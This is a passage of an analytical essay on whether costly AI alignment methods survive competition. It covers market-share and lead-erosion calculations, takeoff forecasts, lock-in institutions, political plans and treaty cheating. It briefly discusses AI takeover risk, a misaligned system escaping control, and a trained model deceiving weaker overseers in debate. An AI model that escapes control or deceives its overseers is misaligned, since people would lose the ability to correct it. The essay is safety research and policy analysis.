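In the earlier example, the careful developer's share falls from 50% to 10% after about 43 periods. How many years that takes depends on how often its rival doubles in size.

| The careless developer doubles | Time for the careful share to fall from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|
| Every year | 43 years |
| Every six months | 21 years |
| Every four months | 14 years |
| Every month | 3.6 years |

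Todd estimated that the frontier companies' combined revenue was growing eightfold a year in 2026, or doubling every four months. At that rate, the careful developer would still have 46% of the market after a year.

These assumptions could not hold for 14 years, because a company that doubles 43 times becomes almost nine trillion times as large. If the leading developers together took in $100 billion a year, ten doublings would bring them to about $100 trillion, nearly the output of today's world economy. The careful developer would still have 37% of the market then. Companies could still take customers from one another after that, but they couldn't all keep doubling.

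A small handicap is therefore very unlikely to displace careful developers through growth alone, though a large one could. If rivals double every four months, careful developers' share would fall to 10% by the end of 2027 only if they grew by just 2% or so in each four-month period. To have that effect, an alignment method would have to almost completely stop careful developers' growth or drive away their investors.

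### The lead clock

A developer can lose its technical lead much sooner than it loses its customers. If a method slows its research by 20%, rivals working at full speed gain 0.2 months on it every month. Starting from early December 2026, a three-month lead would last 15 months, until March 2028, and a six-month lead would last 30 months, until June 2029.

Anthropic and OpenAI are level, so if only one of them accepted a 20% slowdown, it would be three months behind the other after 15 months. If both accepted it, they could stay ahead of everyone else for about one to three years, since their closest followers are roughly three to seven months behind on public measures.

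A developer that falls behind in research can still keep its customers, so research leads can change much faster than market share. Losing the lead matters most if whoever is ahead at a certain moment gains an advantage that rivals can't later overcome, and takeoff could be such a moment.

### How soon might takeoff come?

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026 after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of research at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance.

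The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks its technical lead is worth protecting.

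The study was the main reason for a new forecast by the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

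Their simpler calculations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One, for example, extends the recent trend in AI's judgment about which experiments to run, and another extends Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. The group reasonably concluded that AI was moving faster than they had thought. But since they were so surprised in November, they could be surprised again, in either direction.

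Data from OpenAI seem to support the earlier dates. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it is trained to solve problems or talk to users. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

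AI as a whole is not necessarily improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful. Most of that improvement came from later training. The loss that Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* leaves out this training. The test set was also small.

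The fall could also be a one-time event. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster trend wouldn't last, because that backlog could only be applied once.

Anthropic's speedup may have a similar explanation. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reasoning later. If so, one technique was enough to put OpenAI in front and then let Anthropic catch up, and it affected the race much more than a 20% alignment tax would.

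Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano, whose demand for competitive methods began this debate, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

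The table applies both clocks to these dates, starting in early December 2026. The careful developer begins with 50% of the market.

| Date | Basis | Careful share if rivals double every four months | Careful share if they double monthly | Lead lost to a 20% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Earliest of the AI Futures Project's simple calculations | 48% | 41% | 1.4 months |
| End of 2027 | End of the year in which the project expects a superhuman AI researcher | 46% | 34% | 2.6 months |
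| Mid-2028 | Latest of its simple calculations | 44% | 27% | 3.8 months |
| End of 2028 | Mowshowitz would be surprised by a later date | 42% | 22% | 5 months |
| End of 2030 | Latest reading of Patel's date for superintelligence | 35% | 7% | 9.8 months |

At the current rate of growth, the careful developer keeps at least a third of the market on each of these dates. Its technical lead is much less secure. A three-month lead would last through 2027 but not until mid-2028, so whether the developer could absorb the slowdown depends on a few months' difference between forecasts. Later dates would give researchers more time to reduce the method's overhead, but they would also give rivals more time to catch up.

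### Faster research, shorter leads

Takeoff would speed up selection as well as AI research. If every developer's research became twice as fast, a gap that used to take three months to close would take six weeks. A developer slowed by 20% would then lose the same technical advantage in seven and a half months instead of 15.

A developer whose research speeds up more than its rivals' can slow down somewhat to be careful without falling behind. If Anthropic works at twice its old pace and its rivals haven't sped up, a 20% slowdown would still leave it at 1.6 times its old pace, so its lead would grow. At the bottom of METR's range, the same slowdown would leave it at 0.88 times its old pace, and it would fall behind. OpenAI's data suggest that at least one rival has also sped up.

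An advantage could also compound, because better AI helps its developer build the next system. Suppose AI that is 12 months more advanced, measured at the old pace of progress, doubles the speed of research. A developer with a three-month lead then works about 19% faster than its rival, which doesn't quite offset a 20% slowdown, so the rival overtakes it after about 14 months. A developer with a six-month lead works 41% faster. It is still 13% faster than the rival after the slowdown, so its lead grows. The lead needed to offset the slowdown is about 3.9 months.

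In that case, a small difference in the lead at the start of takeoff could decide the contest. A method that delays the leader by two months might be harmless if the leader starts six months ahead but disastrous if the lead is only five months.

It isn't clear that the feedback is this strong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, more research work adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to, because AI's contribution to research grew a lot while test scores rose by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

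Davidson is less sure of the second stage, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, so a shortage of chips doesn't prevent every speedup. But a shortage could still cap research at several times today's pace. He thinks the evidence favors accelerating progress overall but "could still go either way".

If chips do limit research, leaders and followers might stay close together throughout takeoff, which would give market selection more time, though perhaps still not enough. Over the 18 months that takeoff lasts in Gan's racing scenario, a careful developer would fall from 50% of the market to 28% if its rival doubled every month, and to 2% only if the rival doubled every week. Software might improve that fast, but nobody can double the number of chip factories and power stations every week.

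Copying could also keep a leader from pulling away. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and maybe the model itself. A six-month lead would then be worth much less than the calculation suggests.

### When competition stops

If one developer pulled far enough ahead, it might be able to stop its rivals from building comparable systems. A careful developer in that position could use even a very uncompetitive alignment method, because its rivals could no longer overtake it. But a careless developer could secure its lead in the same way, even if its advantage would otherwise have been temporary.

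Competition could also end without a single winner if the main powers set up institutions that nobody could later change. In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make this technically possible. Human institutions change partly because the people who run them die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its original decision-makers and ask them what a rule was meant to achieve.

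Digital copying also allows error correction. Suppose an institution stores three copies of its rules, and each part of a copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being damaged in a year. If the institution compares the copies every year and keeps the majority version, the chance of an error in any given part is about three in a million per year. More copies or more frequent checks would make errors rarer.

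An institution with accurate memory could still be overthrown, so Finnveden and colleagues also require it to have overwhelming economic and military power, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Under these conditions, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Such an institution would remove two of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Exact copying would prevent new variation, and control over rivals would keep any variants that did appear from spreading. The institution could still allow limited competition, as a government lets companies compete on price but not sabotage each other's factories.

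The philosopher William MacAskill, Davidson's colleague at the research organization Forethought, uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for early events that keep shaping the future indefinitely. Besides AI-run institutions, he considers rulers who no longer die of old age and space settlements that are much easier to defend than to attack. In each case, an early winner would stay in place because even a more efficient later competitor could not challenge it.

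These are arguments about what could happen, and nobody has built an institution like this. It would also have to start with AI that reliably follows instructions, or it might preserve rules its founders didn't want. A careless developer that won the race might therefore be unable to make its own position permanent, and a misaligned system that escaped its control could preserve goals nobody had chosen.

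## If selection is real, is an uncompetitive method no solution?

Even if competition works against expensive alignment methods, such a method might prevent a catastrophe before competition eliminates it. This contradicts step 6 of the selection argument, which is that a method can't prevent the harm unless the dominant systems use it. The slogan that an uncompetitive method is "not a real solution" also makes no distinction between a method that costs its users 5% and one that makes AI ten times as expensive.

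### A 10% gap and a tenfold gap

Christiano expects society to accept safe systems that are somewhat less efficient than unsafe ones, and in another essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, he estimates how large a gap it can handle. He sees a good chance that it can handle a 10% gap, but thinks it is unlikely to handle a tenfold gap. Researchers would therefore achieve more by raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% of the best available than by raising it from 1% to 10%. He doesn't think they need to focus on reaching 100%.

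Large gaps are so much worse than small ones because returns compound. Christiano estimates that a tenfold gain in productivity would increase an investor's relative influence 30- to 1,000-fold in a decade. For example, if ordinary investments earn 5% a year, investments that earn ten times as much, or 50%, grow about 35 times as large relative to them in ten years, while investments that earn 25% more, or 6.25%, grow only 13% larger. AI companies grow much faster than this, so even a small gap would matter sooner, but it would still leave far more time to respond than a tenfold gap.

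Christiano thinks informal pressure could also offset a small efficiency gap without a treaty. For example, he expects many engineers to prefer projects they think benefit humanity, which would make work slightly harder for unsafe projects.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes considers an alignment tax of zero a "pipe dream", partly because a system that waits for people will always be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. He wants the tax to be low, but above all he wants to avoid a tax of 100%, where an unsafe AI can do things that no safe AI can do even with extra time, money and computing power. If the tax is only a 25% overhead, a developer can make up for it by buying more chips.

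If Byrnes is right that only an alignment tax of zero is good enough, then nothing could solve the alignment problem. Some methods, such as training on human preferences, make AI more competitive overall, but powerful AI will probably need others that don't.

### What counts as solving the problem?

Carlsmith defines a solution by its results. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, he writes that people will have solved the problem if they do four things:

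1. They avoid a takeover by misaligned AI.
2. They build superintelligent agents, which are vastly better than humans at every kind of thinking.
3. They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence.
4. They can get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves.

Carlsmith writes "main" benefits to allow for some loss, such as AI that runs 10% slower or arrives later. He would accept a larger loss if accepting it did enough to prevent a takeover.

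This definition requires only what Carlsmith calls adequately competitive safety, a tax low enough for the actual competition. A 50% tax can be low enough if no one else can build anything dangerous, while even a method with no tax can be inadequate if one reckless developer doesn't bother to use it.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, also by Carlsmith, separates the difficulty of the problem from how well civilization responds to it. The performance AI agents lose by keeping their reasoning readable is part of the difficulty, and laws can't change it. But whether that loss is too large to accept depends partly on what companies and governments are willing to do.

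### Four uses for an expensive method

A leading developer could use an uncompetitive method for as long as its lead lasts. Step 2 would not apply, because nobody else would have a comparable system yet. Christiano lists the possibility that a careful project has a large enough lead to rely on inefficient but safe AI until someone develops AI that is both safe and efficient. A shorter lead could be enough if the developer used a limited system for a single decisive act, such as stopping every other dangerous project. The approach fails if rivals steal the model or are already level with the developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic are with each other.

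A developer could also use the method only on its most dangerous systems, which weakens step 1 by reducing the total overhead. If those systems use 4% of the developer's computing power, a 25% overhead on them adds only 1% to the total. But the developer has to know which systems are dangerous, and these probably include the ones that do AI research, where a delay hurts the developer most.

A system aligned with an uncompetitive method could help researchers find a more competitive one for its successor. Step 5 then fails, because the disadvantage ends before unsafe systems can dominate. A safety method's overhead can fall quickly, as it did for Anthropic's misuse filters. The plan fails if the lead runs out before the research is finished. It could fail much more badly if the first system is less aligned than it appears and passes its flaws on to the next.

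Finally, researchers could keep a method ready until governments demand it, which would make step 3 false. A government can't require a method that nobody has developed. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that a crisis leads to regulation only if people have already done the analysis and built the relationships. The post quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. He has become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or desire to adopt. If he is right, governments could already require useful methods, but they may never do so.

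### How much delay will politics allow?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) matches safety work to the time that political support allows. The last column of the table applies his plans to the method that adds nine months to development, described in the first section.

| Plan | Who makes room for safety work | Time available | Is there room for a nine-month method? |
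|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Yes |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Yes |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | No, it would use up even the longest lead |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little | No |

Under a fifth plan, Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. By 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%. These are one researcher's judgments, and the revision shows how uncertain they are, but they imply that methods that require too many resources for Plan D could be very valuable under Plan A.

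Greenblatt nevertheless recommended working mainly on Plans C and D. That is a good reason to look first for methods that require few extra resources, because a small team might persuade its company to adopt them.

In July 2026 a group including Greenblatt published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would slow research, force AI labs to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Timewell, a Japanese company that summarized the scenario, reports that the group gave Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening and a full-speed race a 25% to 50% chance. On those estimates, a method that works only under Plan A has at most a 15% chance of being useful.

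The scenario also depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. Since the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they might have to reach it much sooner.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than Plan A by proposing to halt superintelligence development until developers can build it safely. If everyone complied, even a method that made AI ten times as expensive wouldn't put its users at a disadvantage.

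A method's overhead still matters when there is an agreement, because it determines how much a cheater gains by skipping the method. If the method requires 25% more computing power, a secret project that skips it can keep pace with a legal project with 80% as many chips. If the method requires ten times as much computing power, the secret project needs only 10% as many chips, which are much easier to hide.

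The AI Futures Project thought a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of success under its plan. One reader replied that China might cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow America down even if the secret project failed. Another reader warned in the discussion of *AI 2040* that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspectors could miss even if they counted every large data center. The plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but the reader also wanted penalties for sharing new discoveries.

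### Why defenders still want competitive methods

Christiano's point about foresight applies to all four uses, since a researcher who thinks a 25% tax is tolerable may later find that it has grown to 100%. Someone who insists on a competitive method will notice sooner when it stops being competitive.

People also tend to be too optimistic about exceptions, because each one depends on several things going well. A leading developer that plans to use an uncompetitive method needs its lead to last, its model to stay secure, its managers to keep their promise, and its researchers to finish on time. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's April 2025 safety plan on similar grounds. It lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any of them is false. If each condition were 90% likely and independent of the others, all eight would hold 43% of the time.

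A plan can also become an excuse for going ahead at full speed. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* argues that promising methods with low alignment taxes exist, but warns that people might use them this way. A method with a high tax could provide a worse excuse, because a company could point to it while racing, promise to use it once its systems became dangerous, and then decide that its rivals were too close for it to do so. Such a promise might not hold, since Anthropic has already withdrawn its promise to pause.

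Being uncompetitive may also make some methods unsafe. Christiano made this point in a discussion of debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges the arguments. Debate relies on aligned systems to guide the training of others. If the aligned systems are less capable than the one in training, they may not recognize its deception. The method would then fail even if its developer had no competitors.

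These are strong reasons to prefer competitive methods and to distrust confident claims that an uncompetitive one will be good enough. They don't show that uncompetitive methods are worthless, since the conditions those methods depend on may hold. But defenders of the selection argument can fairly ask researchers to state those conditions. If a method protects people only while its user stays six months ahead, researchers should say so, so that nobody expects it to work in a close race.

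Labels would also make it easier to combine methods or find more than one use for a method. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans that can succeed in several ways. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a leader has enough time to use a method and an independent 20% chance that governments require it. The method then has a 52% chance of being used for at least one of these reasons.

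### A 25% overhead in two situations

If an alignment method needs 25% more computing power for the same work, a developer using it gets 80% as much done with the same number of chips. If research slows down in proportion, a month of work produces 0.8 months of progress. This is probably too pessimistic, because research also depends on ideas and staff, which the overhead doesn't affect. The developer could also avoid the slowdown by buying 25% more chips, if it could afford and obtain them.

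Whether customers choose the aligned system depends on how much they would lose with an unsafe one. In Christiano's simple model, an unsafe system divides its output between what the user wants and goals that nobody chose. Suppose the unsafe system produces 100 units and the aligned one 80. If the unsafe system diverts 30 units to those goals, the user gets only 70 and should choose the aligned system. If it diverts 10, the user gets 90 and is better off with the unsafe system.

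| | Favorable situation | Unfavorable situation |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 6 months | None |
| Does the closest rival use the method? | No | No |
| Overhead | Halves every year | Stays at 25% |
| Output that an unsafe system diverts | 30% | 10% |
| System that benefits its user more | The aligned one | The unsafe one |
| Position after one year | 4.2 months ahead | 2.4 months behind |
| Position after two years | 3.2 months ahead | 4.8 months behind |

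In the favorable situation, the developer never loses its lead. Its overhead keeps halving, so it loses about 3.9 months in total, however long the contest lasts. In the unfavorable situation, the developer falls behind immediately, and its customers have a reason to leave. Both developers use the same method with the same initial overhead, so whether the method is competitive depends mostly on the situation.

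### A more exact verdict

For a leading developer whose rivals skip the method, a better test is whether

D + sT < L.

An alignment method can reduce a developer's lead through a one-off delay and by slowing research for as long as it is used. Hubinger's test of training competitiveness covers only the one-off delay. If a method adds two months of testing and slows research by 20%, a developer with a six-month lead can use it for just under 20 months and stay ahead.

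A developer that passes this test still needs, by the end of that time, a more competitive method, a defense against other people's unsafe systems, or a law that binds its rivals. It also needs those rivals, even the ones still behind, not to build a catastrophically unsafe system in the meantime.

A verdict on an alignment method should therefore include the situation in which it works:

| Type of method | When it can be enough |
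|---|---|
| Costs its users nothing | When every developer whose system could cause a catastrophe adopts it |
| Costs less than the leader's lead | When the leader uses the time to secure a lasting solution before anyone else can cause a catastrophe |
| Costs more than the leader's lead | When an agreement or law binds every capable developer and inspectors can catch cheaters |
| Prevents an aligned system from doing the necessary work at any price | When people can do without that work and stop others from building unsafe systems to do it |

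By this standard, the 25% method could be a solution for a developer that is six months ahead and needs it for two years. It would not be a solution for Anthropic or OpenAI acting alone in December 2026, because the two are level. It could work if both adopted it and finished before their followers caught up.
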